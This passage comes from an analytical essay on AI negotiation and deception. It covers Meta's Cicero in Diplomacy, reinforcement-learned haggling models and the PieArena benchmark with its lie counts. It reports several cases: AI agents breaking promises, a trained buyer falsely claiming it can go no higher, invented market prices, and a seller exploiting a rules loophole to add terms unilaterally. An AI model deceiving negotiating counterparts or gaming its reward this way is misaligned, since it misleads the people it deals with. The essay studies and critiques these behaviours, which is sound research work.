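Park and colleagues tested these claims against the game records. In one game, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. It won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Elsewhere, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and when the other player asked why, it said it had expected Russia to betray it.

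Meta defended Cicero by saying that it could change its plans. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed, but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

Cicero's design shows how both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose that Cicero, playing France, plans to leave England alone this turn and tells England so. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and the attack now has a higher expected value. Nothing requires Cicero to correct what it told England, and the filter that blocks messages likely to hurt its position makes a warning less likely. When the turn ends, Cicero submits its latest plan and attacks. Every message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, but England relied on a promise that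 no longer held, and Cicero benefited.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its arrangement with Germany before its promise to England. They are right about the order of events, but there are two other possible explanations that don't involve a planned lie. The planner chose moves only for the current turn, while the imitation model filled in later ones, so a promise about what Cicero would do if somebody invaded might have had no plan behind it. Or the message may have contradicted the plan and got past a filter that missed about a third of such cases. The published messages don't show which of these happened, if either did.

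The difference hardly matters to the person playing England. Under a purely behavioural definition of deception, Cicero was deceptive if this sort of thing happened regularly and worked to its advantage.

The false excuse is a weaker example. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this could have helped Cicero by making it seem human. But Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life, because people chat about theirs during games. They had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this, and the excuse was most likely an invention that the block missed.

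Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on Meta's team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie. He said this was true even when honesty meant warning the victim of an attack, because people then believed Cicero when it promised peace. He also said that it learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a direct question honestly. That is a fairly demanding standard of honesty for Diplomacy, but it still allows the kind of strategic silence that some definitions count as deception.

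### How much the talking mattered

With funding from DARPA, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, used 24 new games to try to measure how often Cicero broke its word. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. This time the people knew they would face a program, but not which players it controlled.

The researchers asked people to enter their intended orders before each round of talks, and they took Cicero's intended orders from its planner. Software then extracted the moves that players promised or suggested in their messages. A promise counted as broken if the move was missing from the sender's final orders, whatever the reason. Persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their intended orders.

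Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of those to Cicero. The researchers conclude that people were more deceptive. However, Cicero wrote about twice as many messages as each person did, so the rates per player are almost equal, at about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person. The software used to detect broken commitments was also unreliable. About half of those it flagged were false alarms, and it could not detect a broken promise of alliance that didn't name a move. These results are good evidence that Cicero was not unusually treacherous for a Diplomacy player, but they don't show that it was honest.

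People distrusted it anyway. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were also more willing to lie to it. By their own account, about 5% of their messages to Cicero were lies (273 messages), compared with about 2% of their messages to each other (45 messages). Meta AI had reported that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people, but those people didn't know it was an AI.

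Persuasion was a clearer weakness for Cicero. Both Cicero and human players tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages. When people tried to change another person's move, they succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero.

Yet Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. That is impressive, but less so than it sounds, because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places. If all the players had been equally good, Cicero would have won about 14 games.

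To find out whether conversation contributed to this success, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which Cicero played only against copies of itself. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Those three wrote normally in 60 games, could send only messages about moves in 60, and sent random messages from old games in 60. The best kind of communication was worth 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, and the uncertainty range included zero. Starting as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 more supply centres.

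The researchers conclude that Cicero won through tactics. Jonathan May, one of them, was blunter in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), calling its messages "garbage" that did not reflect what it was doing. (The second part is hard to square with how few broken commitments the study found.)

The evidence for superior tactics is strong, but these self-play games can't show that conversation was useless against people. Copies of Cicero plan alike, so they can predict each other fairly well without talking. Human players might well gang up on a neighbour who sends them nonsense. This study did not run the direct test, which would have Cicero send random messages in games against people.

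### Diplomacy after Cicero

Later researchers have mostly used Diplomacy to study language models in general, without building another Cicero. *DipLLM* (2025) is closer to the older approach. It fine-tunes a language model to learn equilibrium strategies for the game, partly because earlier methods needed so much game data.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game, including the conversation. After each round of talks, the model writes a private summary of the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. These summaries could help settle arguments like the one about Cicero, because a model that records an intention to break an agreement it has just made did not simply change its plan later. However, the intention a model writes down may not be what determines its move.

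*SPIN-Bench* (2025) divided the seven powers among two to five players and ran each arrangement with and without negotiation. This helps separate a model's skill at moving pieces from what it gains or loses by talking. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics of people and models in conversation, and relates these to success in the game. It also describes earlier evidence that a prompt alone can shift a model from cooperative to adversarial negotiation. Meta needed a planner, a specially trained language model and a set of filters to build a program that could negotiate at all, so setting one up now takes much less effort.

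### What Meta wanted it for

Meta's stated aim was cooperation. In *CICERO* (2022), the company suggested that the technology could lead to assistants that teach someone a new skill through long conversations. It also imagined video-game characters that understand a player's motives. But it described the broader goal as agents that can "negotiate, persuade, and work with people to achieve strategic goals", which covers much more than teaching.

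Brown and colleagues warned that similar technology could help someone defraud the person they were talking to, and called for more research before anyone used it in real-world applications. Meta still released the code so that others could build on it.

The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* argued that a contest for world domination was probably a poor test of whether AI can learn to collaborate, and that abilities developed for games could end up in deceptive products. Cicero itself is unlikely to be used in such products because it can only play Diplomacy. For the same reason, its training could not have made it less truthful in other tasks. Its method is easier to reuse. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that writing messages to fit a plan, and filtering out those that reveal hostile intentions, would work in any text conversation.

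That paper proposes a scale for classifying research by how much it contributes to deceptive AI, and places Cicero on the scale because of what the system led people to believe. It concedes that the scale would not have flagged the project in advance, since deception was neither the goal nor an expected result. This may be too generous to Meta, because the team knew its training data was full of lies and built a filter to stop Cicero from revealing its attacks.

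## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to haggle

Cicero's language model only imitated messages people had written. Five years earlier, researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, had rewarded a program for the points it earned in conversation. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had pairs of agents chat to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, and the whole pile was worth 10 points to each.

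The agents first learned to imitate thousands of negotiations between people. One agent then trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed partner, with its points as the reward. When both agents kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. Some trained agents asked for an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up in exchange for one they valued. Nobody had programmed this tactic, which works only if the partner believes the agent is giving up something it values. It therefore counts as deception in the sense used here if it happens regularly. Lewis and colleagues gave examples but did not report how often it happened.

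Today's language models already write fluently, so researchers can use reinforcement learning to train them specifically to haggle. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to haggle as a buyer. They describe this as a move from cooperative reasoning to "adversarial surplus extraction". They say ordinary models agree too readily. As buyers, these models give in within a few turns, reveal their limits or exceed their own budgets.

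### The buyer and the seller

The buyer is a version of Qwen3, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is mid-sized, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It haggles over real products from Amazon, 802 in training and another 128 in the tests. The buyer has a private budget, the seller has a private cost, and each can send at most six messages.

Every message contains some reasoning, a line of dialogue, and a formal action such as offering $35, accepting or quitting. The simulator deletes the reasoning before passing the message on, so neither side sees the other's calculations. Because prices appear in the formal action, software can score the result without interpreting the conversation.

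The seller is a copy of the original model and does not learn. Liu and colleagues call it "regulated" because the simulator blocks any sale below cost. Without this rule, the buyer might learn to exploit a seller that mistakenly sells below cost, which would be no use against a competent seller.

When the two sides agree on a price, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. The simulator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

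One of the test products is a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so the surplus is $32.76. The trained buyer got it for $30 and earned

(56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) = 26 / 32.76 ≈ 0.79

The same model before training paid $56 and earned 0.

If the budget is lower than the cost, no price suits both parties. The top of the fraction is then negative for any sale, while the vertical bars keep the bottom positive, so buying always loses points. Ending without a deal scores 0, so the buyer does best by walking away. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the message format, it scores −1 and the negotiation ends.

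Nothing else affects the reward. It has no term for honesty, and the seller's result matters only because a seller offered too little will refuse the deal.

### Credit for the whole conversation

The training algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The buyer negotiates over each product eight times, and since a language model chooses its words partly at random, the eight conversations turn out differently. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the group:

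A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_8) / 8

The standard version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose two conversations earn 0.8, four earn 0.4 and two end without a deal. The average is 0.4, so the best two get +0.4, the middle four get 0 and the failures get −0.4. Training then makes the buyer's words in the best two more likely and its words in the failures less likely. Liu and colleagues did this for 64 products at a time, or 512 negotiations per training step.

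This matters for honesty because every word in a successful conversation gets the same credit. If that conversation includes a shrewd opening offer and a false claim about the budget, training makes both more likely, whether or not the false claim helped. Over many groups, false claims will become more common if the conversations with better results tend to contain them.

Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its original version during reinforcement learning. A similar penalty kept Cicero's planner close to human play. Liu and colleagues set this penalty to zero.

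### Greed, deadlock and recovery

Liu and colleagues divide the 60 training steps into four phases. At first the buyer opened with offers close to its full budget. Over the first 12 steps, its opening offers fell sharply as it learned that lower openings led to lower prices.

By steps 12 to 20, the model was bargaining too hard. Sellers kept refusing, conversations dragged on, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point. A few very good deals made up for the many negotiations that scored zero, so the average reward stopped rising but didn't fall.

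Between steps 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers a little and the deal rate recovered. The buyer then lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in agreement.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the buyer had learned to persuade, using language that kept the seller talking despite the low offers. That is plausible, but they didn't test a buyer that made the same offers in neutral words. By then the buyer had negotiated tens of thousands of times with one unchanging seller, and it may simply have learned at what point that seller gives in.

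### Results against other models

On the 128 test products, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.77. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, earned 0.40, and the untrained Qwen3 earned 0.01. The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 both closed about 92% of their negotiations, so the difference in their rewards came from price. When the trained buyer made a deal, it took 84% of the surplus, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. Training also cut offers above the budget from about 10% to 0.1%.

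A harder test used GPT-5.4 as the seller, which the buyer had never met in training. The trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41, still more than twice the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against itself. But it closed only 75% of its negotiations, while GPT-5.4 closed 91%. (The paper also gives 0.41 as the trained buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals. That cannot be right if a quarter of the negotiations earned nothing; the share would have to be about 0.54.)

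Both sides lose when a deal fails. If we count the surplus on each product as 1 and assume that every product allowed a deal, the buyer got 0.18 and the seller about 0.73 when GPT-5.4 bought from itself, for a total of 0.91. The trained buyer got 0.41 and its seller about 0.34, for a total of 0.75. The trained buyer's share was more than twice as large, but the total was about a sixth smaller.

Liu and colleagues also told the seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly everything. The trained buyer earned a reward of 0.70 against the begging seller, 0.50 against the insulting one and 0.12 against the stubborn one. It beat GPT-5.4 each time, though the size of its lead with the insulting seller is unclear because the paper gives GPT-5.4's reward as 0.13 in one table and 0.23 in another. With the stubborn seller, the trained buyer reached a deal in 40% of its negotiations and GPT-5.4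 in 7%.

GPT-5.4's results hardly support the claim that the begging seller is supposed to demonstrate, that ordinary models suffer from "artificial empathy". GPT-5.4 earned 0.38 from a begging seller and 0.40 from a neutral one. The trained buyer's score fell further, from 0.77 to 0.70, though it bargained harder than GPT-5.4 against both sellers.

### "I can go no higher"

In the transcript of the cologne sale, the trained buyer opened at $10, saying it was really tight on budget. The seller said it couldn't go below $30. The buyer tried $25, and the seller asked for $35. The buyer replied, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer," and the seller accepted.

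The buyer had a budget of $56, which was $26 more than it offered. In its hidden reasoning for the message offering $30, it noted that $35 was within budget and described the $30 offer as a pressure point. The seller, in its own hidden reasoning, then gave as a reason to accept that the buyer had capped its offer at $30. This belief was false, and the buyer gained because the seller acted sensibly on it.

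This seller took "I can go no higher" as a factual claim. Sellers who hear it every day may well discount it as something people just say in a haggle, like "final offer".

The false claim probably added little to the buyer's reward, though. If the buyer had agreed to $35, its reward would have been 21 / 32.76, or about 0.64. Holding out for $30 added at most 0.15. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from starting low and moving slowly, which doesn't require saying anything false.

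It is also hard to say how much of this behaviour came from training. The seller, which had no training in haggling, also misstated its limit. It claimed that it could not go below $30 when its cost was $23.24, though its instructions told it only not to disclose the cost. The buyer's instructions included a sample message that pleaded a tight budget and offered $10, and the trained buyer's opening line nearly copied it. Yet the untrained buyer had the same instructions and told the seller that $56 was its maximum. In these two transcripts, the buyer that stated its budget truthfully earned nothing, and the one that misstated it received a reward of 0.79. Liu and colleagues did not count how often buyers made true or false statements about their budgets across the 512 test negotiations, although researchers have made such counts for models trained on an audience's approval.

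### Sellers, traders and delegates

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, uses similar training for a seller that negotiates with several buyers at once in separate private conversations. The seller has too few messages to bargain fully with everyone, so it has to find out who can pay the most and concentrate on them. General-purpose models tended to fix on the highest early bid, while the trained seller learned to probe other buyers first. Its reward, like that of the buyer trained earlier, depended on the surplus and on following the rules.

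Reading the other side is more valuable in this set-up than in the two-party haggle, because the seller profits from working out each buyer's budget. The seller also has more room to mislead, because buyers can't see each other's conversations and so couldn't check a claim about a rival offer.

Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) present their work in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* as a matter of loyalty to the user. People increasingly ask AI agents to schedule meetings and make purchases, and an agent that reveals its user's budget serves that user badly. Before training, when their small model played a buyer in one simulated marketplace, 62% of its opening messages revealed its price limit or said that it had a limited budget. After training, almost none did, and its average opening offer fell from 96% of its limit to 36%.

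The best argument for training models to haggle is that keeping a limit private is ordinary competence, and a user whose agent can't do it will lose money to anyone whose agent can. But loyalty to the user gives the agent no reason to deal honestly with the other party, who may also be a person. The reward in this study depends only on what the agent's own user gets. In three of the six tasks, Hua and colleagues work out a reference agreement that balances the two sides' interests, but they use it to adjust for each scenario's difficulty. An agent still receives a higher reward for getting its user more than the reference agreement would.

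The economist Dirk Bergemann and his colleagues wanted instead to see whether language models can act as rational traders. For *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), they first ran 15,000 negotiations between five general-purpose models that had not been trained to bargain. The model that got the largest share of the surplus also made the most deals. It opened far from its limit and conceded gradually. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both counts. The instructions recommended aggressive opening offers to all five models, so the experiment shows which models used that advice well, not which would have opened aggressively without it.

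All these studies start from the view that assistants trained to be agreeable bargain poorly, and they mostly find that models do better when they open further from their limit and concede more slowly. In a typical example from Hua and colleagues, the buyer hoped to pay $209 for a used item listed at $275. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model offered $150, then $165, turned down $250 and settled at $190.

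Hua and colleagues separately taught their model to write down what the other side wanted and to predict its next move. Models that predicted moves more accurately got better deals, but accuracy in guessing preferences had little relation to how good the deals were. Knowing whether a seller will refuse $150 is apparently more useful than knowing that it cares about speed. The findings are correlations across trained models, so they don't prove that better prediction caused the better deals.

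### Taking a larger share or making more to share

A model that can sell is useful to a customer-service company, especially if it is small and cheap to run. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), who work on AI at the software company Intercom, trained seller models in four sizes, from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. The contracts being negotiated have seven to ten terms, which the two sides value differently, so a good negotiator can increase the total value of the deal as well as its own share.

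The sellers' scores run from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract. With the same training settings for every model size, the smallest seller's score rose by 0.001 and the largest's by 0.078. For the two largest models, the buyers' losses equalled 88% to 93% of the sellers' gains, so the total value for both sides barely changed. These sellers had mostly learned to take more from the buyer, even though the contracts gave them something to trade.

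That result depends on the settings. When Tabacof and Joglekar tripled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, buyers lost only about half of what the two largest sellers gained, so the total value rose. Rewarding a model for one side's profit therefore doesn't always teach it to profit only at the other side's expense, but the reward is the same whether the profit comes from the other side's loss or from an increase in total value.

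With no negotiation training, the 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.525, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra at 0.504, so beating a much larger general-purpose model at simulated bargaining is evidently not very difficult. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that they should also have tried a simple scripted seller that names a price and waits. Liu and colleagues also compared their buyer only with other language models, so a short script that always opens low and concedes in small steps might come close to 0.77.

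### Where the training goes wrong

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. On one of Hua and colleagues' price-haggling tasks, the untrained model opened below its own target price in just 3% of negotiations, and reinforcement learning alone did not improve it. The researchers first had to train it to imitate example negotiations, a step that Liu and colleagues' larger model did not need.

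Bergemann and colleagues trained their models by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then raised the number of deals again but lost some of the gain in surplus. They attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss. In about 35% of their scenarios, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right outcome was no deal. Liu and colleagues' reward does make this distinction.

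Training a model on one negotiation or coordination task can make it better or worse at others. When Hua and colleagues trained a model on one kind of price haggling, its score on another kind it had not practised rose from 0.17 to 0.49, on a scale of 0 to 1. Training on scheduling meetings lowered a model's score on negotiating a job contract from 0.48 to 0.31. All six tasks involve negotiation or coordination, so they don't measure whether the models became less truthful or helpful as ordinary assistants.

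Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller failed in the oddest way when they trained it at ten times the original learning rate. Its average score rose, but mainly against a buyer from the same model family as the buyers it had trained with. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and nearly all its messages contained stray fragments of computer code.

During training, the seller also learned to exploit a loophole that let it add new terms when accepting an offer, without the buyer's agreement. Tabacof and Joglekar closed the loophole for the tests, but the seller still added such terms in 56% of the acceptances with which it closed deals, compared with 0–5% for the untrained models. This is sharp practice, and the seller learned it from a reward that contained only its own profit and a few small penalties. The researchers trained this version only once, so another run might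 not produce the same behaviour.

### False claims and missing people

Hua and colleagues come closest to measuring dishonesty. On the task where the model first had to learn by imitation, the share of messages citing market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The model had no source of outside prices, so it was making some of these up. They call this "learned bluffing behavior" and count it as a limitation, but don't report how many of the claims were false.

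The increase in invented market prices came during the imitation stage, before any reward for low prices, so reinforcement learning alone is not to blame for it. Reinforcement learning did increase firm language such as "final offer".

Counting false claims would not be especially hard. Liu and colleagues' simulator already compares every offer with the buyer's budget, so it has the number needed to check a claim about that budget. Recognising such claims in free text would take another model and some hand-checking. Bluffs about a "final offer" are easier to check, since the record shows whether the buyer later offered more. Bergemann and colleagues score their traders on whether they respect their limits, how much surplus they take and how often they reach agreement, so a trader could do well on all three measures while lying in every message.

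The 2026 results described here all come from models negotiating with other models. Lewis and colleagues had their agents bargain with people in 2017, and GPT-5, with no special training in negotiation, has since beaten business students. Researchers don't yet know whether reinforcement learning would make a model even better against people. Liu and colleagues' seller has no memory of earlier negotiations and is instructed to reach a deal, whereas a person selling a $70 bottle of cologne might stop replying to someone who offers $10.

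## General-purpose models against trained human negotiators

The students who lost to GPT-5 when negotiating the price of a property were finishing a negotiation course at an American business school and knew they were dealing with a chatbot. Zhu and colleagues ran these sessions to provide a human baseline for their benchmark, PieArena.

In each exercise, the two sides get private instructions describing what they want and what they can get elsewhere if the talks fail. They exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. If they agree, a fixed formula converts the terms into a payoff for each side, so nobody has to judge who negotiated better. Of the 167 sessions involving people, 89 were property sales against GPT-5, 55 were job negotiations against GPT-5, and 23 were job negotiations between two students.

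### The property sale

The student was always the seller and GPT-5 the buyer, with a surplus of $200,000 to divide. Of the 89 sessions, 82 ended in a deal. The researchers analysed 68 of these, chosen at random so that each side spoke first equally often and GPT-5 had extra help with planning in half.

On average, GPT-5 gained $120,551 and the student $79,449. GPT-5 took 58.1% of the surplus without the planning help and 62.4% with it. Its advantage over the students was statistically significant in both cases (p = 0.019 and p < 0.0001), but the difference between the two cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

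Luck therefore doesn't explain GPT-5's lead well, but its role as buyer might. Zhu and colleagues did not have students play this exercise against each other, so we can't tell how well a student buyer would have done against a student seller.

The negotiations between models suggest that roles can matter a great deal. To rank the models, the researchers fitted a formula for the share of the surplus that side 1 can expect:

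expected share = logistic(θ_1 − θ_2 + γx + φ)

The function logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. θ_1 and θ_2 are the skills of the two models. x is 1 if side 1 speaks first and −1 if it speaks second, and γ measures how much speaking order matters. φ is the advantage built into side 1's role.

In a different price haggle, between a homeowner and a contractor, φ came out at 0.477 for models without planning help. If two equally skilled models played that exercise, and we ignore who spoke first, the one in the favoured role would take logistic(0.477), or about 62%. That is as big as GPT-5's share against the students. (Speaking first was a slight disadvantage in the same exercise, but the researchers had balanced this in the human sessions.)

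The property sale may not favour the buyer, and if it favours the seller, GPT-5 did even better than it seems. Swapping the roles in half of the sessions would have shown whether either role had an advantage.

The 60.3% also excludes the sessions that ended without a deal, in which both sides gained nothing. If the 68 analysed deals are typical, then across all 89 sessions GPT-5 averaged about 56% of the available surplus, the students averaged about 37%, and about 8% was lost.

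### Seven issues and no clear winner

In the second exercise, a recruiter and a candidate negotiated seven terms of a job offer, including salary, start date and location. This time the researchers assigned the roles at random, which removes the main weakness of the property sale. GPT-5 had planning help in every session. The students did the exercise at home as their final assignment, just after a lesson on how to trade one issue for another.

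Across 40 balanced deals, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and the 95% range for the students' share was 44.5% to 62.9%. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest lead for GPT-5 to a large one for the students.

Zhu and colleagues conclude only that there is no evidence of a medium or larger difference. They observed a difference of 0.186 standard deviations, and they calculate that a study of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.465. They also report that the data are about three times as likely if the two sides were equally good as if they were not, which statisticians regard as moderate evidence that the sides were equal.

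The researchers are less careful in what they claim about the coaching. They stress that students failed to beat GPT-5 despite a whole course and a targeted lesson, but every student had both, so the study can't show how much either helped. It also can't explain why students did better here than in the property sale, because the number of issues, the coaching, the setting and the roles all changed at once. The assignment was take-home, so it is also hard to rule out that some students asked another AI for advice.

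### Did the agents outperform MBAs?

The researchers announced this work online by saying they had built negotiation agents that outperform trained Yale MBAs. In the paper, they present the work as a benchmark and write that several leading agents "are competitive with trained human negotiators", which is much closer to the evidence.

Only one model, GPT-5, negotiated against people. It outperformed them at haggling over the price of a property but not at negotiating a job. Fewer than half of the students said they were on an MBA programme (42 of 89 in the property sale and 24 of 55 in the job negotiation), though most of the others were also studying business.

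"Built" is the most doubtful part of the claim. The researchers added only planning help to GPT-5. GPT-5 beat the students without that help, and it didn't win the exercise in which it always had it. PieArena's human results are mostly about what an ordinary model could already do, although the announcement makes PieArena sound like a project to build a system that beats people.

An earlier version of the paper called this performance "AGI-level", after artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The researchers did not measure such general ability, and two exercises with students from one school cannot establish it. The current version drops the phrase.

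A more common complaint about such studies is that students aren't professionals. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Herbst and Schwarz, in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform students with some training. The students also had reasons to try, including course credit, personal feedback and a $200 lottery for those who reached a deal. This reasonably justifies using students as a benchmark for classroom exercises, but it is weaker evidence that they can stand in for a professional who has spent years buying property in one city and knows what sellers there will accept.

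### What the planning help does

The help consists of two private steps before each message. In the first, the model updates its notes on the negotiation, which record each side's offers, the best package the other side has proposed, and how much the other side seems to care about each issue. The model is instructed to rate an issue as high if the other side keeps resisting on it and low if the other side gives way easily, and to mark whether each rating is a guess or something the other side stated.

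In the second step, the model uses the notes to write a plan. The instructions recommend ambitious early offers and trades that concede what matters little to the model in return for what matters more. If a candidate insists on location but readily gives up holiday time, the plan might concede the location in return for a lower salary. The first step is social reading and the second prepares for social influence. Both take only about a page of ordinary English.

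The researchers tested the help by having copies of each model negotiate with each other over a job offer, in the same exercise the 23 pairs of students had done. The students' deals achieved 87.4% of the greatest possible surplus. Without help, 3 of the 13 models did significantly better than the students and 6 did significantly worse. GPT-5 achieved 96.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%. With help, 5 models beat the students and none did significantly worse.

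These comparisons count only negotiations that ended in a valid agreement, which makes the help look more effective than it was. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a valid agreement in all 20 of its negotiations without help, but in only 12 of 20 with it. With help, its average surplus rose from 75% to 86% of the maximum in the deals it made, but fell from 75% to 52% if failures count as zero. For Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the average rose from 85% to 96% in completed deals, but fell from 81% to 72% with failures included. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on both measures. Twenty negotiations per model is too few to be sure about any one of them, but the claim that the help brings every model up to human level holds only if failed negotiations are left out.

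The researchers also tested the note-taking alone on 12 of the models. It produced significant gains for 3 of them, compared with 6 for the notes and the plan together. GPT-5 and the other strongest models showed no detectable gain from either version, perhaps because they already do something similar without being told.

### A newer model is not always a better negotiator

Later models may not beat the students by more than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 is the only model in PieArena that negotiated with people, but the models also negotiated with each other. In those negotiations GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5, was clearly weaker at haggling over a price. Putting the two models' estimated skills into the formula above, with no advantage to either role, gives GPT-5 about 59% of the surplus against GPT-5.2, close to the share it took from the students.

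Skill at one kind of negotiation did not guarantee skill at another. Without planning help, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of 13 at negotiating the job offer but eleventh at haggling over a price. How accurately a model calculated the value of its own deal had no detectable relationship with the share of the surplus it took, even though GPT-4.1 was correct only 5.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 was always correct.

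### Counting lies

Zhu and colleagues counted lies, which most of the studies of trained hagglers did not do. They had GPT-5 read each conversation along with both sides' private instructions, so it could check a seller's claim about its lowest price against the real figure.

Under their definition, a negotiator lies if it invents facts to gain leverage, such as a boss who has refused to approve a higher offer, or if it misstates its own limits, its alternatives or the rules of the exercise. Vague phrases such as "budget is tight", unrealistic offers and arithmetic mistakes don't count. By this standard, the cologne buyer lied when it said it could go no higher, but not when it said its budget was tight.

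The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages, and a single message can contain several lies. Without planning help, Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32. GPT-5 told 23 and Grok 4 told 11. A purpose-built negotiator would have to exceed these rates before anyone could blame its training for making it less honest.

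Telling a model to plan how to get more out of an opponent had no consistent effect on how often it lied. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 33 lies per 100 messages to 46, Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 27 to 19, and GPT-5's barely changed.

Most models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 23 lies per 100 messages in negotiations over several issues and 50 in the price haggle. For OpenAI's o4-mini, set to reason at length, the rate rose from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a price haggle leaves little to argue with except claims the other side can't check, such as a rival quote. This is plausible, but Gemini 3 Pro lied less in the price haggle than elsewhere. The tests also included only one price haggle, between a homeowner and a contractor, so the increase may be due as much to the home-repair setting as to having a single issue.

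GPT-5's counts of lies are more trustworthy for ranking models by how much they lied than for measuring their rates of lying. Two people independently counted the lies in 96 of the conversations. Their counts had a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and GPT-5's counts had a correlation of 0.76 with their average, the highest of the eight models that the researchers tried as judges. GPT-5 therefore tended to find more lies in the conversations where people found more, but a judge that reported twice as many lies as people did could have the same correlation.

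GPT-5 was also judging itself and other GPT models. The researchers checked for favouritism and found that the GPT judges gave GPT models slightly lower scores than other judges did. When they excluded every score a judge gave to its own model family, no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

These rates all come from models negotiating with other models, so they don't show how often GPT-5 and the students lied to each other. Unlike the study of Cicero's broken promises, PieArena has no human rate for comparison, so it can't show that models lie more than people do in a negotiation.

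### Whether lying paid

Zhu and colleagues also looked at whether the side that lied more got more of the surplus. Using 3,270 multi-issue negotiations that ended in a deal benefiting both sides, they estimated how side 1's share varied with its lie rate minus side 2's. A one-unit increase in this difference was associated with a 3.23 percentage point increase in side 1's share (p = 0.001).

One unit is a large difference, because it means telling one more lie *per message* than the opponent. If both sides sent six messages, one negotiator would have to tell six more lies than the other. A single extra lie across those six messages would go with a gain of about half a percentage point. Most gaps were well below one unit, and the researchers also report that a typical difference between negotiations (one standard deviation, or 0.575 lies per message) went with a gain of 1.86 points.

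The estimate controls for which two models were negotiating, so it roughly compares conversations in which a model lied more than usual with those in which it lied less. It therefore can't explain why one model tends to take more than another. Grok 4 lied far less than GPT-5.2 and did about as well.

It also doesn't show that the lies caused the gains. Suppose a recruiter refuses to raise its salary offer and falsely says it is the maximum. The refusal alone might have produced the gain, as it may have for the cologne buyer. A negotiator who holds out longer has more occasions to invent a reason, so stubbornness could produce both the lies and the larger share.

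Another problem is that leaving out failed negotiations could make lying look more profitable than it was. If a false ultimatum makes the other side walk away, the liar gets nothing, but that conversation isn't among the 3,270. The analysis also leaves out the price haggle, where most models lied the most.

In the same analysis, negotiators with worse reputations tended to get a larger share. GPT-5.2 judged reputation by rating how suitable each negotiator seemed for repeat business. A reputation one standard deviation worse than usual, relative to the opponent's, was associated with a gain of 1.77 points. But GPT-5.2 had instructions to mark negotiators down for one-sided demands and ultimatums, so part of this finding is that hard bargainers get more.

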